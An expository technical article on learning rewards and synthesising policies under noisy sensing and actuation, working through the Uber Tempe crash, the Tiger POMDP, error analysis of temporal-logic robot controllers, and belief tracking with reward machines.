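# Learned Rewards and Synthesised Policies When Sensors and Actuators Are Noisy

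## Noisy sensing, noisy actuation, and how a policy is derived

A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action from what the agent has observed. The agent may be a robot, an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer or a program in a simulated world. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but for complicated tasks they usually derive it. One way is to estimate a reward function (a numerical score for what the agent does) from people's demonstrations and then compute the behaviour that scores best. Another is to specify exactly what the agent must and must not do and have an algorithm construct a policy that complies. Both methods start from a model of the agent's world. In the usual form of that model, the agent always knows its state and its commands take effect as predicted, but real sensors misread and real motors slip.

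A fatal accident in 2018 shows what can happen when software treats a sensor's output as fact. On the evening of March 18, an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The problem was how the software classified her.

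The software sorted every detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, bicyclist, pedestrian or "other". The class largely determined the path the software predicted for the object. The software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other", so it treated the object as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions in its prediction, but discarded them each time the object's class changed.

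| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, from here on) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | left lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
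| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane |

She was crossing from left to right the whole time, but the software never predicted this. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded her tracked path, and the goals it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle" were up the road. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than its design allowed. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

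The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The changing labels also seem to have mattered. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that when Uber replayed the crash data through the new version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That figure comes from Uber, and the new version included other changes, so nobody can say how much the retained positions contributed.

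Uber's software treated the classifier output *bicycle* as the fact that the object was a bicycle, and kept no record of how uncertain that output was or what the previous outputs had been. Many policies derived from inferred rewards or synthesised from formal specifications do the same. The crash is not evidence against either method, because Uber's software used neither.

### States, observations and beliefs

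The standard model for decisions with uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking a in s. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

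Actuation noise is the difference between the action commanded and what happens. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an office robot that sometimes stays where it is when it should move, and sometimes overshoots a turn. An MDP includes these outcomes in its transition function T, so a policy computed from a correct T allows for them, for instance by keeping the robot well clear of a staircase. But an MDP cannot represent uncertainty about the current state, which arises because the same robot's sensors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner, or a T-junction like an L-junction.

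A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds uncertainty about the state. The agent receives an observation o instead of the state, and an observation model Z(o | a, s′) gives the probability of each observation when action a has led to state s′. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* that policies designed for an MDP tend to perform worse when they run on noisy observations.

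Since the agent cannot know its state, it keeps a belief b, a probability for each state it may be in. After every action and observation it computes a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts the new belief from the old one by accounting for everything the action might have done, so actuation noise enters here. The factor Z corrects this prediction by raising the probability of states where this observation is likely and lowering that of the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent finishes by rescaling the numbers to add up to 1.

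A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues has both kinds of noise. Four squares lie in a row, and all look identical except the third, which is the goal. A robot starts on one of the other three, each equally likely, and tries to move east. It moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and a wall at either end stops it. After the prediction step, the probabilities are about 0.07 for the first square, 0.30 for the second, 0.33 for the goal and 0.30 for the fourth. If the robot then does not see the goal, the correction step sets that square's probability to zero, and rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability of the fourth square is 0.74, so the robot has located itself fairly well even though its moves are unreliable and the squares it saw look identical.

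The belief holds everything in the history that bears on the present state, so an agent that has computed it correctly, which requires the right T and Z, gains nothing by remembering more. A single best guess loses information that the agent may need. The office robot might be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it acts on the likelier of the two, it may be badly wrong, and it might do better to go and read a sign first. In a POMDP, reading a sign is an action like any other, and its value comes from the better decisions that follow.

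### The Tiger problem

The classic small example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Each arrangement is equally likely at the start. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, a new round begins with the tiger placed at random. Listening does not move the tiger, so the problem tests the effect of sensing noise alone. For the same reason, the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes it as lacking meaningful dynamics.

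Take a policy that listens once and opens the door that sounds safe. Anyone who treats the sound as fact will predict a return of 10 − 1 = 9 per round. The true average is

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 1 = −7.5

An 85% reading is good evidence, but it isn't enough on its own to justify opening a door, because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the treasure. Opening a door breaks even only when the belief that the treasure is behind it reaches 100/110, or about 0.91.

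A second listen changes the picture. If it agrees with the first, the belief that the tiger is where it sounded rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97, and opening the other door is then worth about +6.7 before listening costs. If the two listens disagree they cancel, and the belief returns to one half. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy for an endless, discounted series of rounds, and it comes down to one line: keep listening until the tiger has sounded twice more on one side than on the other. An agent that follows it listens about 2.7 times per round on average and nets roughly +4. (The series of rounds matters. If the game ended at the first door, with no discounting, a lead of three would do better, at about +5.2, because there would be no next round to hurry towards.)

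The agent can follow this rule without computing beliefs. A counter with five settings is enough: level, left ahead by one, right ahead by one, left ahead by two, and right ahead by two. The agent opens a door when either side leads by two. Such a counter is a finite-state controller, a policy that moves between a fixed number of memory states as observations arrive.

The rule depends on the 85% accuracy. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 65%, the optimal policy waited for a lead of five, and *Convex Is Back* (2025) also notes that the belief needed to make opening worthwhile varies with hearing accuracy. An agent that kept the old rule with the worse sensor would open doors at a belief of 0.78 and lose an average of almost 15 points each time, before listening costs. Designers often know an accuracy only within a range, which makes it harder to choose a rule.

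In an MDP model of the same game, the agent knows where the tiger is, so listening only loses a point. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) uses a variant with different payoffs to argue that approximate solvers built on the fully observed problem are unsuitable for Tiger, because with the uncertainty removed they recommend opening the safe door immediately.

Language models can also make the one-listen mistake. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, had GPT-4o, by then an old model, play 40 episodes of Tiger. Given one raw reading, it opened a door immediately every time, chose wrongly in 8 episodes and averaged −12. When a separate program did the Bayesian update and gave the model only the exact belief, it listened 1.45 times on average, chose correctly in 38 episodes and averaged about +3. The sample is small, and the uncertainty intervals of the two averages overlap.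 The same belief-fed set-up averaged −9 in a further 25 episodes, so the size of the gain is unknown. The change in behaviour is easier to trust, because the model never listened in any of the 40 raw-reading episodes.

The same experiment also tested the update's correction and prediction steps by removing each one. Without the correction step, the belief stayed at one half whatever the agent heard, and 23 of 25 episodes ran out of time with the agent still listening. Removing the prediction step made little difference, as expected, because the tiger does not move while the agent listens.

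Tiger is a tiny problem, but Chattopadhayay and Halder note that finding an exactly optimal policy for a POMDP is, in general, PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is finite and undecidable when it is infinite. In practice, the first result puts large problems out of reach, and the second means that no algorithm can solve every case. Most practical methods therefore compute approximate solutions.

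### Ways for a sensor to be wrong

The 15% error rate in Tiger is the most benign form of random error because each listen errs independently of the others. The chance of two wrong readings in a row is only 2.25%, so repeated listening helps, but other kinds of error need different remedies.

Averaging repeated readings does not remove a constant bias. If a range finder always reads ten centimetres long, averaging only makes the agent more confident in the wrong distance. If the designer knows the bias, it can be included in Z and does no harm. If it develops after deployment through calibration drift, which Kraske and colleagues give as a typical cause of trouble, both Z and the beliefs computed from it are wrong.

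When a sensor returns no reading, skipping the correction step is right only if missing readings are independent of the state. A camera that fails in glare loses readings when it faces the sun, so a missing reading is evidence about which way it is pointing. Similarly, the robot in the row of squares learned a good deal from not seeing the goal. The usual treatment is to count "no reading" as another observation with its own probability in each state.

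Correlated errors share a cause. Suppose an echo in the corridor makes the tiger sound as if it were behind the wrong door, and the echo lasts for the whole round. The second listen then repeats the first, whether or not the first was right. An agent that treats the two as independent arrives at a belief of 0.97 and values opening the door at +6.7. The correct belief is still 0.85, and opening the door is worth −6.5. The agent cannot detect its mistake from the readings, because they agree. Including the echo in the state fixes this by letting the agent be uncertain about the echo as well as the tiger. Running the same image classifier on ten nearly identical video frames creates the same problem on a larger scale.

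An adversary times errors to do the most damage. In Tiger, an opponent who can falsify only a few readings would save them for moments when the count already favours opening the tiger's door and one more false sound would make the agent open it. The overall error rate could still match that of an ordinary noisy sensor. Engineers also use an imagined adversary for worst-case analysis. Kraske and colleagues distinguish an adversary who must choose one distorted observation model and keep it from one who may vary the distortion with the history. The second can do at least as much harm, so a guarantee against it also covers the first.

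Actuators have similar faults. A wheel may slip at random, one motor may always pull to the left, or a whole series of commands may fail because the floor is wet. All of these faults belong in T. Modelling the failures on a wet floor as independent slips is the same mistake as in the echo example.

### Two routes to a policy

When nobody can write down a good reward function, a designer may use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to look for the reward that best explains an expert's demonstrations. IRL had an early success in helicopter flight. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how researchers used recordings to infer an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of the flight, then used those preferences to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

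Explaining behaviour requires a model of how people choose. People do not always choose the best action, so a common choice is the Boltzmann model, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 8, the better one gets a probability of 88% at β = 1 and 55% at β = 0.1. (Arora and Doshi divide by β instead of multiplying, so their β is the inverse of this one.) By Bayes' rule, a reward function is more plausible the more probable it makes the observed choices. These choices rarely identify a unique reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with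 any demonstration.

Arora and Doshi's definition of IRL assumes that the learner has observed the demonstrations perfectly. They warn that the transition model must precisely account for noise in the expert's actuators, or the learner may mistake an actuator error for a choice. β does not solve this problem, because it describes imperfect choices, and a motor fault is unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted.

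Noise in the demonstrator's own senses can distort the inferred reward just as badly. In Tiger, a demonstrator who follows the optimal rule still opens the tiger's door in 3% of rounds because they misheard. Suppose an observer can see the tiger and wrongly assumes that the demonstrator can too. With β at 0.1 and the true payoffs, the Boltzmann model makes the tiger's door about 60,000 times less likely than the other, so it predicts far fewer of these mistakes than the observer sees. If the observer keeps β and the treasure's value fixed and adjusts the penalty for opening the tiger's door to fit, the estimate is about 25 instead of 100. A policy computed from that reward would open doors on much weaker evidence than the demonstrator did.

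The second route, synthesis, starts from a specification. Engineers often write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about how things unfold over time. Its basic operators include "always", written G, and "eventually", written F. For a delivery robot one might write

G ¬stairs ∧ G F dock

which reads aloud as "always not on the stairs, and always eventually at the dock". The first half forbids the stairs for good. The second half is stronger than a plain "eventually at the dock", which a single visit would satisfy. Putting "always" in front means that at every moment another visit still lies ahead, so the robot must return to the dock again and again.

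A labelling function connects the formula to the model by listing which of the labels "stairs" and "dock" are true in each state. The synthesis algorithm converts the formula into a small automaton that tracks progress, combines it with the MDP and computes a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This probability is proven for the model, but it holds for the physical robot only if T describes the robot's motors and the robot can tell which labels are currently true. When the label "stairs" comes from a camera, it is sometimes wrong, and the formula cannot express that a label is only probably true.

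A specification can also require something that a noisy sensor makes impossible. For example, if the Tiger agent hears correctly 85% of the time, no policy can ensure with probability 1 that it eventually finds the treasure and never meets the tiger. More listening can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, but some doubt remains whenever the agent opens a door, and never opening one also fails the requirement. *Revelations* (2024), which studies POMDPs with specifications of this kind, contains a variant in which a listen gives the right hint 80% of the time, the wrong hint 15% of the time, and an unmistakable sign of where the tiger is the remaining 5%. In this variant the agent can meet the requirement by ignoring the hints and waiting for the sign, which takes 20 listens on average. Under the original game's rewards, 20 listens would lose 20 points, while opening the treasure door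 would gain only 10.

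## A robot with a guaranteed controller and imperfect sensors and motors

A designer can synthesise a controller as if the robot's sensors and motors were perfect, then calculate how often it will fail with the real ones. *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2011) does this for sensor misreadings. *Analyzing and revising high-level robot behaviors under actuator error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2013) addresses failed movements, and *Analyzing and revising synthesized controllers for robots with sensing and actuation errors* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2015) addresses both.

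Their controllers react to events that the robot does not control, so the specification has to cover the environment as well. It takes the form "assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the robot". For a robot that carries parcels out through a door, a simple version would be

G F open ⇒ (G (¬open ⇒ wait) ∧ G F delivered)

or "if the door is open again and again, then the robot always waits while it is closed, and always eventually makes another delivery". Without the assumption, no controller could comply, because somebody might lock the door for good.

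Formulas of this type belong to a fragment of LTL called general reactivity (1), or GR(1). Each side can contain starting conditions, rules about what may change from one step to the next, and goals to reach again and again. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes GR(1) as more restrictive than full LTL but less computationally demanding. The computation needed for synthesis falls from doubly exponential in the length of the formula to polynomial in the number of states.

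The synthesis algorithm returns a finite-state controller in which each memory state determines what the robot does. If every sensor and motor works, the robot satisfies its part of the formula whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions. If the environment violates them, the formula requires nothing of the robot, because the formula is an implication and an implication with a false first half is true. A door sensor stuck at "closed" therefore leaves the robot waiting forever without violating the formula, judged by the robot's own readings.

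### Putting the errors back

The analysis builds a probabilistic model around the finished controller without changing it. For each fact about the environment, the model includes both the true value and the value the robot senses, such as whether a door is open and whether the robot senses it as open. The controller reacts only to the sensed value. The model links the two values using the sensor's false-positive rate (how often it reports something that isn't there) and false-negative rate (how often it misses something that is). The designer then assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of each commanded movement, including failures, and to the possible changes in the environment.

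At this point nothing in the model is left open. The controller settles every choice and chance settles the rest, which makes the model a Markov chain, in effect an MDP with the policy already filled in. A program called PRISM then performs probabilistic model checking: it computes the probability that a run of the chain satisfies a given LTL formula. The error rates can come from experiments or simulations. (If the designer knows them only within bounds, the single probability that PRISM returns is too precise.)

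Some invented numbers show how the parts interact. Take a door that is open half the time, independently at each step. The sensor reads a closed door as open 2% of the time and an open door as closed 5% of the time. When the robot tries to go through, it moves with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. In any one step it gets through with probability 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.4275 and hits the closed door with probability 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.009. Otherwise it tries again. The chance that it gets through before it hits the door is

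0.4275 / (0.4275 + 0.009) ≈ 0.979

The motor's 0.9 cancels out of this fraction, so a better motor makes the delivery and the collision both happen sooner but doesn't change the odds between them. Halving the false positives cuts the risk of a collision from about 2.1% to 1.0%, while removing the false negatives hardly changes it. Johnson and Kress-Gazit likewise obtained the probability as a function of the error rates for small models, but used a single numerical value for large ones.

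### When the controller has no next move

A misreading can also give the controller an input it does not cover. Suppose the specification assumes that another vehicle moves only between neighbouring regions. The synthesis algorithm then does not have to plan for a jump across the map. A single wrong reading of the vehicle's position can look like such a jump, and the controller may contain no transition for it.

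The model handles this by first looking for another controller state in which the robot and its surroundings are the same and a suitable transition exists, preferring the one whose goal most closely precedes the current goal. If there is no such state, the chain enters a deadlock state, which it never leaves. A failed movement can have the same result by putting the robot in a situation that never arises when the motors work. *Enhancing tolerance to unexpected jumps in GR(1) games* studies this problem on its own and characterises which unexpected transitions a GR(1) controller can tolerate.

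Deadlock is easy to overlook because a robot that has stopped permanently may still satisfy every safety rule, even though it will make no more deliveries.

### Avoiding an adversary

The main example in the 2015 paper is a robot that must repeatedly visit three places, G1, G2 and G3, without ever sharing a region with an adversary. The adversary patrols five regions between these places, R1 to R5. The synthesised controller has 75 states. On the way from G1 to G2, the robot goes through R1 unless the adversary is there, in which case it goes through R2. Before it enters R3, R4 or R5 on the way to or from G3, it waits for the adversary to move to R1 or R2. With perfect sensing and movement, the robot never shares a region with the adversary.

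When its sensors or motors can make errors, the robot sometimes fails to avoid the adversary. If it senses the adversary perfectly but its movements can still fail, it avoids the adversary throughout a fixed period with probability 0.933. If it moves perfectly but can still misread the adversary's location, the probability is 0.891. Each figure depends on the error rate assumed for the part that can still fail, so the comparison doesn't show that sensors matter more than motors.

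As the motors become more reliable, the robot's chance of avoiding the adversary first falls and then rises. A robot that can never move always avoids the adversary, because it stays in G1, where the adversary does not go. As the probability of a correct movement rises from zero to about 0.4, avoidance becomes less likely because the robot reaches the dangerous regions within the period. Above 0.4, avoidance becomes more likely again, presumably because a more reliable robot carries out the strategy as planned and leaves those regions promptly.

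A designer who checked only avoidance could conclude that a broken motor is best. Johnson and Kress-Gazit therefore also computed the probability that the robot visits all three places at least once in the period. That probability is low when the robot moves badly. Misreading the adversary has little effect on it unless the error leads to a deadlock.

These figures apply only to a fixed period, because small error rates compound. If each step has a 0.99 probability of being error-free, independently of the others, the probability that 100 steps are all error-free is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of 100 error-free steps, the robot needs an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. The delivery robot above has about a 50% chance of hitting the door by its 33rd delivery. Over an endless run it is certain to hit the door eventually, so it now has zero probability of satisfying the formula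 that its controller was guaranteed to satisfy.

The calculation for 100 steps gives only a rough estimate of how often the robot fails. Many errors are harmless, such as mistaking one distant region for another, and the failure probability from the Markov chain includes only those that lead to a violation. Errors also compound less when they are correlated. For example, a sensor that was wrong throughout 1% of runs and right throughout the rest would leave 99% of runs free of sensor errors.

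### Revising the specification

Johnson and Kress-Gazit also wrote algorithms that use the model to suggest improvements. There are four kinds:

- A new safety rule. The algorithm finds the states from which a violation in the next step is most likely, looking further ahead if there are none, and proposes a rule against the behaviour they have in common. Given two doors, it might rule out the one that opens and closes more often.
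- A restriction on where the robot starts. The algorithm computes the probability of success from each starting position and keeps the best.
- A better component. The algorithm raises each accuracy figure slightly, recomputes the result and reports which change helped most.
- One goal fewer. The algorithm finds the goal that the robot is most likely to be pursuing when it first breaks the requirement, and proposes dropping it.

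All four helped in the adversary example, but adding a safety rule or dropping a goal can make things worse. Either change requires synthesising a new controller, which may replace the risky behaviour with something riskier. A new rule can also make the task impossible, for instance by closing the only corridor to a goal. Dropping a goal changes the task itself, and a program that kept dropping goals unsupervised would eventually leave the robot safe but with no goals. Johnson and Kress-Gazit therefore leave the decision to the designer, who also has to watch for suggestions that clash. For example, once G3 is no longer a goal, the robot has no reason to use the dangerous corridor unless it starts at G3.

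The calculations are slow. Finding a new safety rule took 475 seconds with five regions open to the adversary and 3,526 seconds with eight. The largest problems that Johnson and Kress-Gazit analysed had over 4,000 controller states and nearly 25,000 Markov chain states, and checking one formula from one state took 28 seconds. A search for a safety rule repeats that check for most of the states, so it could take about eight days on one processor. The checks are independent, so several processors could share them. All of these calculations take place before the robot is deployed.

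A more basic limitation is that the controller still treats its latest sensor reading as correct. A revision can keep the robot away from places where misreadings are dangerous, or require a better sensor, but it does not make the robot weigh one reading against another.

### Giving the probabilities to the synthesis algorithm

The alternative is to include the noise in the model from the start and synthesise a policy that allows for it. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2012) models a robot with noisy sensors and actuators as an MDP and computes a policy from a formula in a probabilistic relative of LTL. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) uses full LTL and allows the facts in the formula to be uncertain as well.

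The robot moves between regions and may end up in the wrong one, with known probabilities. Each fact holds in a given region with a known probability, and the robot finds out whether it holds by going there. Each state of the MDP consists of a region and the facts found in it. The algorithm calculates each transition probability by multiplying the chance of reaching the region by the chance of finding those facts there. It then combines the MDP with the formula's automaton in the usual way and looks for sets of states in which the robot can remain forever while satisfying the formula. A linear program finds the policy most likely to reach one of these sets.

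In the worked example, a robot collects a surveillance task, visits one of two regions, waits to see a particular event and returns for the next task. In one region it sees the event on 80% of visits, so it sometimes has to go back and needs 1.25 visits on average. The MDP has 15 states and the automaton has 52, so the combined model has 780.

The method can use an ordinary MDP because the robot always knows which region it is in and reads the facts there correctly. The 80% is how often the event occurs, not how often the camera is right. If the camera made mistakes, the policy would maximise the probability that the robot's *record* satisfies the formula, and the record could be wrong. Ding and colleagues described control with uncertain observations of the state as an open problem.

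They also assume that what the robot finds on each visit is independent of earlier visits, which suits a parking space that fills and empties faster than the robot travels, but not an object whose presence in a room never changes. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) points out that some earlier planners that model facts as changing over time can wait for ever for something that was never there. Its own method treats the facts as fixed but unknown. The robot starts with a probability for each fact, changes it to 0 or 1 when it comes close enough to look, and recomputes its policy. This removes the endless wait, but it again relies on accurate readings at close range, because a misreading would be recorded on the map as certain. Taheri and Aksaray defend this reliance on the ground that modern sensors are accurate.

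### Choosing when and what to sense

A robot that may be unsure of its state can plan as though it could see everything, then look more carefully whenever that plan needs more information. *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) develops this approach for a robot playing a game against its environment. The robot keeps a set of the states it might be in, without probabilities, and looks up what the full-information strategy would do in each. If all of these actions are safe in all of the states, it picks one at random. Otherwise it uses a sensor to rule out some of the states and tries again.

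At the door, for example, the full-information strategy is to go if the door is open and wait if it is closed. A robot that doesn't know whether the door is open cannot safely go, so it checks. Fu and Topcu prove that the robot satisfies its specification with probability 1 if the available sensors can always narrow down the possible states far enough. The method also avoids solving the partial-information game in advance, which takes time exponential in the number of states.

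Each sensor in this method must give the true answer to some question about the state, though that answer may be limited. The Tiger agent's hearing would be useless here because it never rules out either door. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) instead uses a full probabilistic model and drops the requirement of probability 1. Its algorithm improves a joint policy for acting and sensing step by step, and the result may be only locally optimal. Active sensing can also emerge without separate sensing actions. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that measures its position well in light areas and badly in dark ones. Maximising the margin by which the robot meets its specification favours routes through the light, because a better position estimate increases that margin.

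A designer may instead want to know which sensors to install. Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu (2014), in *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis*, consider a robot that moves sideways by exactly two units but forwards by anything from 1 to 1.5, and whose forward position sensor reports only occasionally. After four unobserved forward moves, its position is uncertain by up to two units. If no controller can keep such a robot safe, their algorithm produces a counterexample, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. It then checks whether a robot with complete information could do the task. If so, the facts that the successful strategy depends on indicate which sensors to add, or how precise the existing ones must be. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) considers whether a limited number of location sensors can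 be placed so that the expected cost stays below a threshold.

### Full LTL with noisy observations

The problem that Ding and colleagues left open has no complete solution. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) explain in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* that for a requirement such as "visit the dock again and again", no algorithm can always determine even whether some policy has a probability above zero of meeting it. An algorithm can, however, determine whether some policy meets it with probability 1.

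They build on that one decidable case. Their program searches for sets of states from which a single policy is certain to succeed, whichever state in the set is the true one. The value of a belief is at least the highest probability it assigns to any such set. The program then searches for actions that lead to beliefs with high values, which gives a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

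The words "single policy" are essential because an earlier method gave a belief full credit if an agent that could see the state would succeed from each possible state, even if those states call for opposite actions, as in Tiger. In a small test problem, the earlier method reported a success probability of 1 but produced a policy that succeeded with probability 0. Zhou and colleagues' method found a policy with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.8.

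The new method handles combined models with over 40,000 states, taking about 190 seconds to set up the rewards and about as long again to plan. Its results on models of that size are weaker. On the largest grid, it reported a probability of 0.000 of reaching a goal without entering a trap. On a smaller grid, that probability was 0.334, while the probability of reaching the same goal repeatedly without entering a trap was 0.530. Completing the second task also completes the first, so the true optimum for the first must be at least as high. Zhou and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the first task's larger automaton, which makes the search harder. A low probability from this method may therefore mean only that the search stopped too early.

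### Limiting the damage from a disturbance

These probabilistic methods all need error rates, but the method in *A Theory of Robust Software Synthesis* (Majumdar, Render and Tabuada, 2011) needs only a bound, γ, on how far a disturbance can push the system from the state it should have reached. The algorithm computes a controller that reaches its target exactly if there are no disturbances, and otherwise gets within σγ of it, where σ is a constant that the algorithm makes as small as possible. If σ is 2 and the disturbance is at most half a metre, the robot ends up within a metre of the target. Majumdar and colleagues show that under an ordinary synthesised controller, even a bounded disturbance can sometimes drive the system to any state.

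The guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the measure of distance reflects the consequences of an error. Ending up slightly off target may matter little for a robot approaching a charging station, but being one region away from where it should be could cause a collision for the robot avoiding an adversary.

A designer can also compute how large a disturbance the robot can tolerate. Tumova and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle for which they could not easily estimate the force of the currents. They might find no plan if they overestimated the force, and could lose the vehicle if they underestimated it. They therefore computed the largest disturbance under which a controller could still meet the specification, along with that controller. An operator can compare this limit with the conditions at sea before deciding whether to launch.

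## A mining agent that cannot reliably recognise gold

A robot in a small grid world has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It always knows which cell it is in and its movements never fail, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it may reach the depot without knowing whether it has brought gold. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to study reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error using the rewards it earns.

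A reward of the form R(s, a) cannot describe this task if s is only the robot's position, because arriving at the depot deserves a reward only if the robot dug up gold earlier. A reward machine solves this by adding a small automaton that records progress and determines the rewards. The one for this task has three states:

- u₀: no gold yet. Digging up gold leads to u₁, and arriving at the depot ends the episode with a reward of 0.
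- u₁: gold collected. Arriving at the depot ends the episode with a reward of 1.
- u₂: finished.

Once the state includes the robot's position and the state of the reward machine, rewards no longer depend on anything earlier, and ordinary MDP methods apply. Like the automata used in synthesis, a reward machine needs a labelling function, which here determines at each step whether "gold" and "depot" are true.

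The robot cannot consult the true labelling function. It recognises the depot perfectly, but for gold it has only a detector that estimates the probability that each cell contains some. In the grid that Li and colleagues use, the four cells in the right-hand column all contain gold, and the detector gives each a probability of 0.8. Two cells in the second column contain only pyrite, but the detector gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The depot is in the bottom left corner, so the pyrite is closer to it than the gold is. Each move incurs a penalty of 0.02, and digging incurs none.

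### Progress as a hidden state

Li and colleagues prove that a task like this is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs (s, u), where s is the state of the world and u is the state of the reward machine. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is the usual T(s′ | s, a) if the true labels for that step take the reward machine from u to u′, and zero otherwise. The agent receives the same observations as before, so it never observes u directly. At the depot's edge, the mining robot knows s exactly but needs a belief about whether u is u₀ or u₁.

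The detector does not appear in this POMDP. It computes its output from what the agent has already observed, so its accuracy affects only how easily a learning algorithm finds the optimal behaviour, not which behaviour is optimal. In principle, the mining robot could ignore its detector and learn from the rewards alone that the nearby cells are worthless.

### Three ways to track progress

The simplest method, which Li and colleagues call Naive, treats each detection as true. If the detector gives a cell at least a 50% chance of gold, the robot records that digging there produced gold. This is correct everywhere except at the 0.6 cell, where the robot wrongly records that it has gold after one dig. Since nothing leads from u₁ back to u₀, the mistake lasts for the rest of the episode.

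Independent Belief Updating keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. At every step it moves probability along the machine's transitions, in proportion to how likely the detector considers the labels that trigger them. For the mining robot, each dig in a cell with probability p multiplies the belief in "no gold yet" by 1 − p. One dig in the 0.3 cell gives a 0.3 belief in having gold. A second dig raises it to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after k digs it is

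1 − 0.7ᵏ

Five digs bring the belief to 0.83, more than a single dig in a 0.8 cell would give, and ten bring it to 0.97. But the correct belief, given the detector's output, stays at 0.3 however often the robot digs there, because the cell either contains gold or it does not, and the second dig brings up the same kind of rock as the first. Treating the digs as independent is the same mistake as counting an echo twice in the Tiger problem, and Ding and colleagues' planner would make it here too.

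In a grid, the remedy is to count each cell only once. If the detector's errors in different cells are independent, digging in two cells that each have a 0.8 probability of holding gold gives a belief of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 that at least one of them does. The second cell then adds 0.16 to the expected reward and takes a move or two to reach, each of which subtracts 0.02. This is harder with camera images, because no two are exactly alike and nobody knows how strongly the errors on similar images are correlated.

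Li and colleagues' third method, Temporal Dependency Modelling, leaves this to a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The network takes the whole history and outputs a belief over the states of the reward machine. It trains on histories paired with the machine's true state at each step. With enough of these, it can learn that a repeated detection adds little new evidence.

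### Evidence that arrives late

Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if it would produce the correct belief after every history, given the best possible detector of the kind it uses. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state of the world, because the best possible detector then makes no mistakes, but only the history-based method is consistent when part of the state is hidden.

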